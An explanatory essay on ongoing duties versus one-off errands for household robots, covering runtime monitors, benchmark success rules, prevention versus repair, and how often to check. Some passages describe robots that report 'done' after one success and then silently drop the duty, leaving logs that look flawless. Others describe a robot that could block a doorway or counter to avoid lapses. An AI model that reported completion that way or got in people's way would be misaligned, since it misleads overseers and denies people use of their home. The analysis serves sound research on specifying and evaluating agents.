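Seeing the counter clear once, at 08:06, permanently confirms "eventually clear", so a robot told to clear the counter can then safely report "done". No finite record can refute "eventually clear", because someone might tomorrow clear a counter that has been cluttered for a year.

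"Always clear" is false exactly when "eventually not clear" is true, so a single cup refutes it. No finite number of clear minutes can confirm it, including the 234 before lunch.

No finite observation can settle whether "again and again clear" is true of a counter. At 12:05, for example, one item is left on the counter. The sentence is true if the robot clears up after every mess forever, and false if nobody ever clears the counter again. Both futures are possible whatever has been observed so far. "Always clear from some time on" can't be settled either, since the counter might stay clear forever or somebody might clutter it once a day forever. A planner that assumes its last state repeats forever is therefore assuming something that no observer could confirm.

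No finite record can settle a claim about the long-run average either, such as "the counter is clear at least 90% of the time", because any finite record, good or bad, could be followed by an endless run of the opposite kind.

A finite observation can show either that "clear until released" was met or that it was violated. Alpern and Schneider split "until" into a safety part, that the counter is never cluttered before the release, and a liveness part, that the release eventually comes. A cup left on the counter at noon, before the release, permanently violates the safety part. If the release comes before any cup appears, both parts are true and later cups don't matter.

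The last row is the most useful for a household. Without a time limit, an observer can never say that the robot is too late. A ten-minute limit lets the observer recognise a failure, and a release lets them recognise a success, so a duty needs both if anyone is to judge it from a record.

A rule that only forbids lapses is incomplete. Manna and Pnueli describe a classic mistake in specifying programs that share a resource, in which the designer requires that two programs never use the resource at once but forgets to require that each program eventually gets a turn. A system in which no program ever uses the resource then meets the specification. Similarly, a kitchen robot could avoid every lapse by blocking the doorway, so the designer would also have to require that the family can use the counter.

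### A monitor for the counter day

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a trace as it unfolds and reports when the part read so far, called the prefix, settles whether a sentence is true or false. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart designed a monitor with three outputs: "true" when the prefix confirms the sentence, "false" when the prefix refutes it, and "inconclusive" (here "undecided") otherwise. They argue that two outputs would be misleading, because a user needs to know whether a rule is certain to hold or has merely not been broken yet.

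The monitor uses two automata, one for the sentence and one for its negation, each a machine that moves between states as it reads the trace. The states that still allow an endless continuation the automaton accepts are worked out in advance. If the automaton for the negation has no such state left, the sentence is true. If the automaton for the sentence has none left, it is false. In the worst case the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but for almost all of the common patterns tested, it had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

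One of their examples has the same structure as a duty. A C++ program must not start a thread (a parallel strand of work) until it has finished initialising. The monitor outputs "undecided" until either happens, then "false" if the thread started first or "true" if initialisation finished first. For the counter, a lapse corresponds to starting a thread, and the release corresponds to finishing initialisation. The counter's monitor also needs a stopwatch that runs while the counter is cluttered and nobody is cooking, and resets when either changes.

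*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) explains that logics for finite traces, like those used in planning, don't suit this work because they apply to finished traces, and a monitor has only the beginning of a trace that is still going on. At 12:05, with lunch still on the counter, a finite-trace logic would treat the day as over.

The output "undecided" is accurate but not very informative, since it is the same at 11:00, when the counter is clear, and at 12:05, when it is not. In 2007 Bauer and colleagues therefore proposed four outputs, splitting "undecided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false" depending on whether the sentence would be true or false if the trace stopped now. They used two versions of the operator "in the next state". When there is no next state, one version counts as false and the other as true.

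Here are both monitors on the first robot's day.

| Time | Stopwatch | Three outputs | Four outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00, three items | Starts | Undecided | Presumably false |
| 08:06, clear | Resets at 6 minutes | Undecided | Presumably true |
| 12:00, two items | Starts | Undecided | Presumably false |
| 12:10, clear | Resets at 10 minutes | Undecided | Presumably true |
| 18:00, cooking | Off | Undecided | Presumably true |
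| 19:00, pans left | Starts | Undecided | Presumably false |
| 19:05, clear | Resets at 5 minutes | Undecided | Presumably true |
| 22:00, "that's all for today" | Off | True | True |

The three-output monitor is undecided for fourteen hours and then outputs "true". In the second kitchen, the stopwatch reaches ten minutes at 12:10 with both items still there, and the monitor outputs "false".

The last column depends on how the designer writes "until". The ordinary operator requires the release to come, so the refined monitor would output "presumably false" all day because nobody has released the robot yet. The table instead uses "weak until", which is also true if the release never comes and no lapse ever happens. In that case the sentence is false with the ordinary operator, but the three-output monitor stays undecided forever with either one. Bauer and colleagues use a similar pair of traces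 to warn against assuming that a rule holds because nothing has gone wrong for a long time. If the monitor would stay undecided forever, that inference is sound for safety properties, but not for every property that a monitor can check.

Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no continuation could ever lead to "true" or "false". For "again and again clear", even the empty prefix is ugly, so the monitor has a single state that always outputs "undecided". The same was true of 44 of the 97 common specification patterns they tried. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) notes that only some of the prefixes that give an inconclusive output are ugly. At 11:00, for example, the ten-minute rule and "again and again clear" are both undecided, but only the ten-minute rule can be settled later.

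Designers can check whether a monitor could ever reach a verdict on a goal before they install a robot. Spot, a software toolkit for temporal logic, sorts formulas into Manna and Pnueli's classes. Of 55 common patterns, it classifies 37 as safety properties and 12 as recurrence properties. The reactive formula of van Riemsdijk and colleagues is also a recurrence property, so a monitor for it would never reach a verdict.

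*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) gets more information from the same record by grading the answer. For "always clear", the monitor outputs four symbols, one each for always clear, clear from some time on, clear again and again, and clear at least once. Each symbol is 1 if the record has confirmed that version, 0 if the record has refuted it, and a question mark if neither. At 08:00 the output is 0???, because the counter is already cluttered. At 08:06 it becomes 0??1, and further observation never changes it.

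The discussion so far assumes that the monitor observes everything. If the robot is charging in another room from 12:00 to 12:20, the monitor can't determine whether somebody left lunch on the counter for more than ten minutes. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds outputs for such cases, including one that means "unknown, but it will never be satisfied", given the monitor's information. That output is correct here from 12:20, because no later observation can fill the gap. The monitor can never output "true", although a lapse in the afternoon could still make the output "false".

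### What a success detector can report

Many robots have a success detector, a program that judges from camera images or sensor readings whether a task is complete. It needs only two reports for an errand, "done" and "not done", but four different ones for a duty.

| Report | Evidence | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | No lapse and no release so far | Keeps watching and clears up any new mess |
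| Violated | The stopwatch has run out | Clears the counter anyway and records the lapse |
| Released | The release condition S is true | Stops |
| Failed | The failure condition F is true | Stops and tells somebody |

The detector does not report "done" because nothing on the counter can justify it. An image of a clear counter at 08:06 supports "clear now", which is a weaker claim than "holding". To report "holding", the detector needs a record of how long each mess lasted. To report "released", it needs to hear the person say so or read a clock. After the release, it can also report whether the robot kept the rule all day.

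Reporting "violated" requires a change to the monitor. Once Bauer and colleagues' monitor outputs "false", the output never changes, and they note that monitoring can stop. Stopping is reasonable if one breach defeats the rule's purpose, but a robot that misses the noon deadline still has to clear away lunch and stay on duty until 22:00. The designer should restart the monitor after each lapse and count the lapses. Otherwise, if the robot was late at 12:10, the output would not reflect anything it did for the rest of the day.

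### How robot tests decide success

Robot benchmarks differ in when they check the result. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on rewards from a model that watches video, a run succeeds if the condition is true at any timestep, so briefly lifting an object is enough. The paper calls this consistent with earlier work on learning manipulation by trial and error. *OpenRUA* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents that control robots on three existing benchmarks. Its evaluator checks the condition at every simulation step, keeps a success even if the state changes later, and ignores the agent's own claim to have finished. *ManipScope* (2026) also records a success when the robot meets the conditions during execution.

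In *Mind2Act World* (2026), a run ends when the robot completes the task, so the run would not record a cup rolling off the shelf a second later.

*LIBERO-Industry* (2026) checks all the goal conditions at a time fixed in advance, so a part that the robot places correctly and then knocks over counts as a failure. One of its two partial scores also includes parts that were already in place when the robot started, so it reflects whether the robot keeps them there. If a robot has to add four parts to a tray that already holds two, and it places all four but dislodges one of the original two, it scores 100% for the transfer and 83% (5/6) on the wider score.

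A designer could also require the condition to hold for a set number of steps in a row. This screens out flukes, such as an object that is in the right place only while it is falling. But a finite observation can still confirm "clear for thirty minutes in a row at some point", so this is an achievement goal that takes longer to complete.

Some tests let the agent decide when to end a run. *EMMOE* (2025), a benchmark for robots that move around and handle objects, includes an End action, and its Success End Rate is the share of runs ended by the agent that were successful. In one run, a robot puts a yellow box into a fridge, closes the door and issues End at step 16. Another run reaches the 20-step limit without an End. The same measure would work for an ongoing duty if End counted as correct only after the agent had been released from the duty.

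Suppose a test of "keep the counter clear" runs from 08:00 to 22:00, and a third robot ignores the counter all day, then finishes clearing it at 21:55.

| Rule | Responds all day | Stops at 08:06 | Clears only at 21:55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear at any step | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Clear at the last step | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Clear for 30 minutes in a row | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Clear when the agent stops | Pass, if it stops at 22:00 | Pass | Pass |
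| No lapse until released | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Each of the first four rules passes at least one robot that neglected the duty. A longer holding time would help only if it exceeded 234 minutes, and that threshold depends on when the family has lunch.

### The measured gap between passing and stopping

Researchers often report two scores for the same navigation runs, which shows how much the choice of rule matters. The success rate counts runs in which the agent stopped near the goal, and the oracle success rate counts runs in which it was near the goal at any point. Zhou and colleagues tested general-purpose models with a STOP action and report both rates for a benchmark in which the agent follows written directions through a simulated building. Near means within three metres of the goal. Each figure below is an average of three runs over the same 100 episodes.

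| Model | Near the goal when it stopped | Near the goal at any step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.0% | 58.3% | 9.3 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.3% | 73.3% | 5.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7% | 78.3% | 7.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3% | 84.7% | 2.4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 86.7% | 3.7 points |

With extra navigation tools, the gaps ranged from 2 to 11 points. The most capable models generally had smaller gaps. Haiku 5.5 would score almost a fifth higher under the any-step rule than under the stopping rule. The gap in a home could be larger or smaller, because these agents mostly lost the goal by walking past it, whereas a household robot would lose it because someone changed the room, for example by putting down a cup.

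Zhou and colleagues also examined the 18 failures in one run of Opus 5.5, using the same model to read the logs, without independent human checks. In all 18, the agent chose to issue STOP before it ran out of moves. In five of them, it had been within three metres of the goal at some point, so the any-step rule would have raised the score from 82 to 87. In one of the five, it crossed a stair hall close to the goal, went on to the next doorway and stopped 3.62 metres from the goal. In 15 of the 18 closing messages, the agent wrote that it could not confirm its arrival, but the interface has no way to mark a STOP as uncertain.

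The definition of the goal state can matter even more than the timing. In an object-finding test, Zhou and colleagues asked a volunteer to do the same 100 episodes as the models. The volunteer thought that more than 95% of the attempts had succeeded, but scored 85% when success meant stopping within one metre of an approved viewpoint and 43% when the limit was 0.1 metres. A tester would have to decide whether a fruit bowl or a damp cloth counts as clutter before comparing rules about when the counter must be clear.

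### What episodic tests remove

Zhou and colleagues argue that the format of these tests is a limitation. Each trial ends in a reset, so the robot does not start the next one with an out-of-date map, unfinished work, accumulated errors or a room it has already changed. A high success rate therefore does not by itself show that a robot could keep working without resets.

They define an "autonomous embodied agent" by what it can do without resets. It must:

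- accept new goals while it is running, including ones that interrupt or revise old ones;
- remember the layout of the home, people's preferences, unfinished work and earlier failures;
- check the effects of its actions and recover when something goes wrong;
- stay within limits on computing, memory and energy, which includes charging itself;
- adapt as people and routines change, and ask for help when it can't resolve something safely.

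Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that episodic tests are valuable for measuring what a robot can do. A reset lets testers give every robot the same problem. They also say that their own experiments are episodic and don't show that any model meets the definition.

A robot could also meet their definition without having an ongoing duty. It could handle a continuing stream of goals, with good memory and a charged battery, while every goal was an errand. For example, it could clear the counter whenever somebody asked and never check it otherwise. A test of a duty has to remove the reset, but it must also include outside events after the robot first succeeds and a signal to stop.

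In the simulated home of ElMallah and colleagues, each episode includes people with their own activities and a timeline of events. Each task names an event that wakes the agent and a fixed point at which the episode ends. Testers could judge a duty at that point, as they could at a preset expiry. But because an event wakes the agent, the test does not show whether the agent would have been watching on its own.

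*RobotAgentBench* gives the robot no task list in its household scenarios, so the robot has to find out what needs doing. One of its measures, the recovery rate, is the share of observable physical failures that the robot follows with a success at the same task. This resembles restoring a maintained condition, except that the robot is recovering from its own failures rather than from changes caused by other people.

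Tests in real buildings can run much longer. *Physical AI* cites the STRANDS project, whose robots operated autonomously for a combined 104 days across four deployments. It also cites a project in which contamination in sorted waste fell by up to 53%, or 39% when more people were around. Contamination is a good measure for a duty because it describes the state of the bins rather than the number of jobs the robot completed.

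A test can expose the second robot in minutes rather than days. A tester could let the robot clear the counter, then wait one minute, put two items down and wait ten more minutes. If the first clear-up takes six minutes, the test takes 17. The any-step rule would have ended the test at minute six, while the ten-minute rule fails the second robot at minute 17.

Showing that a robot is reliable can take years. If a robot handles n messes without a lapse, and each mess is an independent trial with the same chance of failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the chance is below about 3/n. After 30 messes, that limit is about 10%. With two messes a day, a robot that misses one a year has a failure rate of 1 in 730. Showing that a robot does better than that would take about 2,190 messes without a lapse, or three years.

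## Repair, prevention and how often to look

To shorten its lapses, a robot has to look at the counter more often so that it can clear up each mess sooner. It can also prevent messes, but to do that it has to predict them.

### Reactive and proactive duties

*On proactivity and maintenance goals* (Duff, Harland and Thangarajah, 2006) distinguishes reactive maintenance goals from proactive ones. An agent with a reactive goal waits until the maintained condition is false and then restores it. An agent with a proactive goal predicts the effects of its plans and avoids those that would make the condition false.

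Thangarajah and colleagues put both behaviours into one construct. With m for the maintained condition, it is

maintain(m, π, R, P, S, F)

S and F end the duty as before, and R is the recovery goal. The additions are a prediction function, π, and a preventive goal, P. The agent adopts P when π predicts from the agent's beliefs that m will become false. Thangarajah and colleagues do not specify how π works, but suggest lookahead reasoning as one method.

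In an air-crash example, the robot Alpha has 30 minutes of battery left and predicts that it will need at least 15 to reach the area it still has to search. If the return trip takes as long, Alpha would have no time left to search, so it recharges first.

Alpha's prediction is easy because its own movements drain the battery. Harland and colleagues make such predictions by estimating the resources that each goal will use. They think it is rational for an agent to suspend or abort a goal that would break a maintained condition. If several goals together would break the condition, the agent may still be able to pursue some of them safely. Suppose a rover has 60% charge, must stay above 30% and has planned three trips that each use 12%. All three would leave it with 24%, but it can make any two and finish with 36%.

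Predictions based on a plan go out of date when the world changes. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes a system that rechecks the whole plan during execution and detects goals that have become unachievable because of a fault or a change in the environment. Earlier versions responded only after a goal had failed. Engineers applied the new version to battery energy on a lunar rover, where an early warning leaves the operators more options.

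### The margin a robot needs without predictions

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, use the battery to show how prediction allows a less conservative maintenance condition. If the agent can predict how much power its plans will use, the condition can be that the charge stays above zero. Otherwise, the designer has to set a higher limit, such as 20%, so that the agent can still reach a charger from wherever it is when the charge falls that low.

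The 20% battery threshold matters only as an early warning that helps keep the robot from running flat. It works because a battery drains gradually. A cup is either on the counter or not, so a designer who wants the counter completely clear cannot set a warning at an earlier level.

Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of goal on a simulated Mars rover, using a scenario from Duff and colleagues. The rover moves around a 20 by 20 grid with a charging depot in the centre and has to visit between 1 and 15 random places. Each move uses one unit of its 40-unit battery. The reactive condition was a charge above 20 units. That covers the worst case, since no cell is more than 20 moves from the depot, but it is wasteful when the rover is closer. A rover one move from the depot with 20 units left violates the condition, though it needs only one unit to get back. The proactive condition was a charge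 greater than the number of moves back to the depot.

One experiment compared four rovers. Two used the methods of Duff and colleagues. The reactive one went straight home to recharge when its charge fell to the limit, and the proactive one estimated the charge each trip would use and recharged first if it would hit the limit on the way. The other two used a new scheduler that simulates many random ways of interleaving the steps of the rover's goals, then picks the most promising next action. The scheduler's reactive version considers recharging only after the charge limit is violated, and its proactive version may consider it at any time.

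All four rovers visited every place, so Wu and colleagues compared their average battery use over 100 runs. The reactive method of Duff and colleagues used the most power, and their proactive method used less. Both versions of the scheduler used less still, and the proactive version used the least. The reactive scheduler therefore used less power than a rover that could predict violations but considered its trips one at a time. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the scheduler's ability to merge steps that serve several goals.

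This evidence about efficiency comes from a simulated world without outside events. Only the rover's own moves drain its battery, so it can predict its charge exactly. The scheduler also assumes that an agent with no other goals and no violation should wait, because waiting best preserves the current state. That is true of the parked rover, which stays charged, but a counter can become cluttered while a robot waits.

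### Prevention when the world can spoil a plan

White, Tate and Rovatsos tested prevention against outside events in *Improving Plan Execution Robustness through Capability Aware Maintenance of Plans*. Their system, CAMP-BDI, runs a simulated team of delivery trucks and support vehicles. In the simulation, landslips block roads, rain floods them, and some places become dangerous.

Before it carries out a step, a CAMP-BDI agent projects the rest of its plan forward from its current beliefs. It flags any later step that will no longer be possible, and any step whose estimated chance of success is below a set threshold. It then looks for extra steps that would make the flagged step possible again, or for another way to achieve the same result. For example, a truck can call a bulldozer if its road is blocked, or look for another route before it drives into a flooded road.

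The rival system replanned only after a step failed. A failure could have lasting effects, such as destroyed cargo, a toxic spill on the road or a damaged vehicle. White and colleagues varied the chance of each effect from 20% to 80% and ran each system ten times at each setting, with 100 deliveries per run.

| Measure | Chance of lasting damage | CAMP-BDI | Replans after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
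| Deliveries completed | 20% | About 95% | 61.9% |
| Deliveries completed | 80% | About 95% | 26.6% |
| Planning calls per completed delivery | 20% | 9.91 | 5.62 |
| Planning calls per completed delivery | 80% | 11.03 | 19.51 |
| Steps per completed delivery | 20% | 15.69 | 21.47 |
| Steps per completed delivery | 80% | 16.88 | 29.31 |

When consequences were mild, prevention took nearly twice as many planning calls per completed delivery as the competing method. When they were severe, it took little more than half as many, because the competing method kept planning from worse and worse positions.

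Small differences in how often single steps succeed account for much of the gap. About 99.7% of CAMP-BDI's steps succeeded, compared with 87% to 91% for the rival system. A delivery of 16 steps has a 95% chance of finishing without a failure if each step has a 99.7% chance of success, but about a 19% chance if each step has a 90% chance. A third system, which did not try to recover from failures, completed 19.5% of its deliveries at the mildest setting.

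CAMP-BDI protects plans, so once the truck has delivered its cargo, it no longer matters whether the road is open. White and colleagues compare their method to a proactive maintenance goal that lasts only until the relevant step begins. The method also depends on designers who know the domain well enough to write the function that estimates each step's chance of success. It doesn't remove the need for repair, since White and colleagues expect that some failures can't be prevented in any realistic setting.

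The result is a good argument for prevention when one failure makes the next more likely, as with a stranded robot or a kitchen fire. A cup left on the counter, however, does not make the next cup harder to move. In CAMP-BDI, a designer can account for such differences by setting the threshold for a type of step to zero, so that the agent repairs failures of that step instead of trying to prevent them.

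### Equilibrium: no reason to act yet

A robot that can both repair and prevent has to choose which to do and when. In 2016, Grosinger, Pecora and Saffiotti proposed a general rule for this in *Making Robots Proactive through Equilibrium Maintenance*. The designer sorts the states of the world into desirable and undesirable ones, and supplies a model of how the world will change if the robot does nothing. The robot uses the model to look K steps ahead for opportunities, which are actions that would lead to a desirable state. If there are none, the system is in equilibrium and the robot has no reason to act.

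There are four basic kinds of opportunity. All but the first come in two versions, depending on whether the relevant future state is possible or certain.

| State of the world | When the robot should act | On the counter day |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable now | Now | 12:00, clear away lunch |
| Undesirable now, but the action will only help later | Later | 18:30, clear the pans once the cook has left |
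| Will become undesirable | Later, when it has | 11:00, plan to clear up at noon |
| Will become undesirable | Now, to prevent it | 11:59, keep lunch off the counter |

Grosinger and colleagues prove that the robot will reach a desirable state within K steps if it looks far enough ahead and starts in a state from which its actions can achieve one.

In a demonstration of the method on a real robot, the user had to take pills at mealtimes. In the morning, the robot predicted that a reminder would be useful at lunch, so it waited until noon to give one. The user ignored it. In the evening, nothing was wrong yet, but the robot predicted that the user would be unwell at night without the pills, and that it could not act once he was asleep. A second reminder might have failed too, so it brought him the pills. A purely reactive robot would have waited until he was unwell, when it could no longer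 do anything.

This was one run with a hand-written model. The researchers told the user when to change rooms and advanced the time of day by typing it in. The test shows that the method can run on a real robot, but not how often its predictions would be right in an ordinary home.

Equilibrium precisely defines when the robot may stop acting, but the duty continues, since the robot looks for opportunities again whenever the state changes. Equilibrium also doesn't guarantee that all is well. Grosinger and colleagues point out that a system could also reach it because no action is possible any more. A kitchen robot with a broken arm would be in equilibrium next to a heap of dirty dishes, which agent theory would treat as a failure of the duty.

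### When prevention is wrong

When several opportunities exist, the method of Grosinger and colleagues ranks fixing a present problem first, then preventing a future one, then planning a later repair. That order suits pills, but it could lead a robot that keeps a counter clear to get in people's way. If somebody walks in with a plate at 11:59, the robot can keep the counter clear by parking in front of it, and the method ranks this above waiting a minute and clearing up afterwards. A designer who anticipates this can prevent it by also marking "the family can't use the counter" as undesirable.

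Grosinger and colleagues give a milder example of bad timing. They say it would be pedantic for a robot to remind its user about pills at breakfast when lunch and dinner are still to come. But if the user will be out for the rest of the day, the robot should bring the pills at breakfast.

A rough rule is to prevent a violation if its probability times the harm it would do exceeds the harm of preventing it. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that someone will put lunch on the counter, ten minutes of clutter would do the family 10 points of harm, and keeping them off the counter would do 100. Prevention would avoid an expected 9 points of harm and cause 100, so the robot should allow the clutter. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that a pan will catch fire, which would do 100,000 points of harm, and interrupting the cook would do 50. Prevention would avoid an expected 2,000 points of harm and cause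 50, so the robot should step in even though a fire is unlikely. The points are invented, but rough estimates are enough to decide both cases.

| Duty | Cost of a violation | Cost of prevention to other people | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the counter clear | Minutes of clutter | They can't use the counter | Repair |
| Keep the robot charged | A stranded robot and lapses in its other duties | Usually none | Prevent |
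| Keep the pan from burning | A fire | An interrupted cook | Prevent |
| Keep the freezer shut | None for minutes, spoiled food after hours | They have to ask for their ice cream | Repair promptly |

The robot can also prepare for a clean-up, which has some of the benefit of prevention without getting in anybody's way. The noon clean-up took ten minutes, exactly the limit. If the robot emptied the dishwasher at 11:45, the clean-up might take six.

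Prevention is harder to evaluate than repair. A repair is recorded as a cluttered counter followed by a clear one, but after prevention the record contains only a clear counter, whether or not the prediction was right. A robot that acts on poor predictions could therefore spend months removing cups that people still want, and the mistakes would not appear in its record. To test the predictions, the designer can have the robot log them for a few weeks without acting on them, then count how many came true.

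The person assigning the task may not have thought about whether they want repair or prevention. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* allows a promise to maintain something to be read as reactive (repair) or proactive (prevention). Someone who asks for a clear counter probably wants it cleared again when things pile up, but someone who asks a robot to keep the toddler away from the stairs certainly wants prevention.

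### How often to look

A robot has to notice a problem before it can repair it. If it checks the counter every T minutes and messes arrive at random times, it finds each mess an average of T/2 minutes after it appears, and T minutes after at worst. Checking every ten minutes therefore means an average delay of five minutes, plus the time the robot takes to clean up.

Under the ten-minute rule, the interval between checks, T, plus the time needed to clear up must not exceed ten minutes. At its morning pace of two minutes an item, the robot would need four minutes for the two lunch items, so it could leave up to six minutes between checks. At its actual noon pace of five minutes an item, it needed all ten minutes, so it met the rule only because it noticed the items as soon as they appeared.

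If there is no hard limit, the designer can balance the cost of looking against the cost of delay. Let c be the cost of one look, d the cost of a minute of unnoticed mess and λ the number of messes per minute. The average cost per minute is

c/T + λdT/2

and it is lowest when T = √(2c/(λd)). With two messes in the 840 minutes of the counter day, and a look that costs as much as six seconds of mess, the best interval is about nine minutes. If the mess were a hundred times more harmful, the interval would shrink to a tenth of that, about 55 seconds. Four times as many messes would halve it.

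The robot can also use a prediction to decide when to look. If lunch usually arrives around noon, it could check every two minutes from 11:45 to 13:00 and every 20 minutes for the rest of the day. That takes about 76 checks, compared with 84 if it checked every ten minutes all day. It would notice lunch things after one minute on average instead of five, but would take an average of ten minutes to notice a snack at 15:00. If the prediction is wrong, the robot makes a few unnecessary checks, whereas a mistaken preventive action could deprive somebody of their lunch.

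Sensors that report changes can replace many of these checks. Grosinger and colleagues put pressure sensors under the chairs to track where the user was, and their robot reconsidered what to do only when its estimate of the state changed. A pressure mat on the counter could do the same for cups. But the robot would get no signal whether the mat was broken or the counter was empty, so it would still have to look occasionally.

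### False alarms and second looks

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If the robot checks once a minute from 08:00 to 22:00 and wrongly detects an item in 1% of checks on a clear counter, it would raise about 840 × 0.01 = 8.4 false alarms a day. With two real messes to find, about four alarms in five would be false.

The robot can require two checks in a row to agree. If errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of false alarms falls to about 0.08 a day, or one every 12 days. This adds a delay of one minute for a perfect detector. A detector that misses a real cup 10% of the time would take about 2.3 checks on average to see it twice in a row, compared with 1.1 to see it once.

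Assuming that false detections are independent underestimates false alarms, because whatever causes a false detection at 10:00 is often still there at 10:01. If a shadow or a stain makes half of all false detections repeat at the next check, the expected number of false alarms is about 4.2 a day, fifty times as many as under independence. Checking again from another angle or with a different sensor helps more than checking again from the same place.

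How much evidence a robot should require before acting depends on what it will do in response. A false alarm that sends it across the kitchen to an empty counter wastes a minute, but if a false alarm would make it remove something, a second look is worth the delay. For a smoke alarm, the designer should accept many wasted trips rather than have the robot wait for confirmation.

### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

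A thermostat that turned the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20 would switch constantly as the temperature wavered around that point. Thermostats therefore usually leave a gap, which engineers call hysteresis, for example turning on at 19 and off at 21.

A kitchen robot needs the same gap between the probability at which it sets out and the probability at which it turns back. If it sets out whenever it thinks an item is more than 50% likely to be on the counter and turns back below 50%, then estimates of 52%, 48%, 51% and 49% over four minutes make it set out twice and turn back twice. If it sets out only above 80% and turns back only below 20%, it stays where it is throughout. The wider gap makes it slower to respond when the evidence is weak.

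Maintenance goals for a quantity, such as a battery's charge, also need a gap between the level that triggers recovery and the level that ends it, and the maintain construct makes it easy to leave this gap out. If the rover must keep its charge above 20 units, the simplest recovery goal is to raise the charge above 20. The rover would achieve this at 21 units, leave the depot, use one unit and have to turn round. If the recovery goal is a full battery of 40 units, the rover gets 20 moves before the next violation. The version by Thangarajah and colleagues separates the recovery goal from the condition, so a designer can write "charge above 20" as the condition and "fully charged" as the recovery goal.

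A robot keeping a counter clear has a similar choice. It could wait until there are three items and then clear everything. It would make fewer trips, but the counter would often have one or two items on it, so the condition it maintained would be "at most two items".

### Letting uncertainty decide where to look

A robot with duties in several rooms can't watch them all at once, so it must decide where to look next. ExRAP, a planner by Yoo and colleagues, jointly decides where to look and what to do.

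It splits each standing instruction into a condition to check and an action to take. For "The mug should always be on the coffeetable", the condition would be that the mug is somewhere else, and the action would be to put it on the coffee table. Four of the 19 instructions for VirtualHome, a household simulator, use the word "always" in this way. The rest are mostly trigger rules, such as closing the cabinet if it is open. Another instruction is to put all visible mugs in the microwave to sterilise them. If the robot held both mug instructions at once, it could carry the same mug back and forth indefinitely, and a gap between thresholds would not prevent this.

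For each question, the language model uses up to 12 facts from the robot's memory to estimate the probability that the answer is yes. The planner's decay rule discards any estimate that becomes more certain without new evidence. At step 42 of one run, for example, the model estimated a 25% probability that the TV was off. One step later, with the same information, it estimated 11%, so the planner discarded the second estimate.

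When the probability exceeds 50%, the job goes on the robot's list. The planner then scores each possible movement by how much it helps with the listed jobs and how much closer it brings the robot to things the robot is unsure about. In another example, the robot had last seen the towel at step 35, and by step 92 its estimate for the towel instruction had reached 50%. It went to the bathroom to look, although it was fairly sure that the TV needed attention. The interval between checks therefore varies. Yoo and colleagues found that the value of checking rose steadily until the robot looked and then dropped, and it rose more in homes that changed quickly.

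In tests in VirtualHome, ExRAP handled five instructions at a time, and the condition of one instruction changed every 8, 6 or 4 steps. The table gives the share of triggered tasks that each system completed, averaged over ten runs. The best of the other systems was LLM-Planner, which also uses a language model to choose each step.

| System | Change every 8 steps | Every 6 steps | Every 4 steps |
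|---|---|---|---|
| ExRAP | 61.1% | 55.1% | 50.1% |
| LLM-Planner | 41.0% | 39.9% | 34.6% |
| ExRAP without the decay rule | 47.3% | 43.9% | 27.9% |

At the fastest rate of change, the full system scored 49.7%, almost 22 points more than the system without the decay rule. The margins of error are wide, about 9 points either way for the full system and 15 for the reduced one, but the reduced system did worse at all three rates. Without the rule, the robot kept returning to places that were relevant to several instructions and neglected the rest, so it didn't recheck its old beliefs about the neglected places.

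Yoo and colleagues ran these tests with Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024. With a larger model from the same family, LLM-Planner rose from 39.1% to 47.2%, while ExRAP barely changed, from 54.9% to 55.1%. The gap halved, so a good memory may matter most when the language model is weak, and the gap may be smaller still with current models.

Even at the best score in the table, the robot failed to complete nearly four in ten triggered tasks. The scores also don't measure how long each condition held. ExRAP's average delay, the other score, fell from 11.8 steps to 8.6 as the home changed faster, although the robot completed fewer tasks. The delay may have fallen because slow tasks were more likely to go unfinished and so were left out of the average.

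Suppose two robots each have to keep a mug on a coffee table for 100 steps. In both homes, somebody moves the mug at step 10 and the robot puts it back at step 15. Somebody moves it again at step 90 in the first home and at step 20 in the second, and neither robot notices. If each move counts as a separate repair task, both robots complete one task out of two, with a delay of five steps. But the mug is on the coffee table for 85 steps in the first home and 15 in the second.

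## Errors from mistaking one kind of goal for the other

A robot that treats an ongoing duty as a one-off job leaves work undone, often after it has reported success and people have stopped checking. The opposite mistake makes the robot do work that nobody wants, and people usually notice it sooner because the robot is in their way.

Researchers do not yet seem to have measured how often robots make either mistake with an ongoing duty in a home. Yoo and colleagues tested standing instructions, but their planner keeps them by design, so it had little chance to drop one. Most of the evidence comes from one-off tasks in simulation, where agents misjudge the end of a task, lose a state they have reached or carry on too long, so any conclusion about duties from these tests is an inference. Error rates for duties could be higher, because a longer period gives more chances for errors, or lower,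 because a robot that keeps looking can correct its mistakes.

### Dropping a duty after the first success

When the second robot marks "counter clear" as done at 08:06, it deletes the goal and its checks. At noon its camera may well record two cups, but the robot has no rule for acting on them, so a better camera would not help. The robot's log would show one completed task and no failures, so anyone who read only the log would think nothing had gone wrong.

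The nearest test of this error is *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents 100 tasks that involve watching a simulated website, such as telling the user when a share reaches a certain price. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still working or watching when the ten-minute simulation ends. Completion rates across the three models and two ways of waiting ranged from 46% to 75%. The failures include agents that missed the event or responded wrongly, so these rates don't show how often agents stopped too early. In the other 80 tasks the agent may stop once it has dealt with the event, whereas a robot with an ongoing duty must continue.

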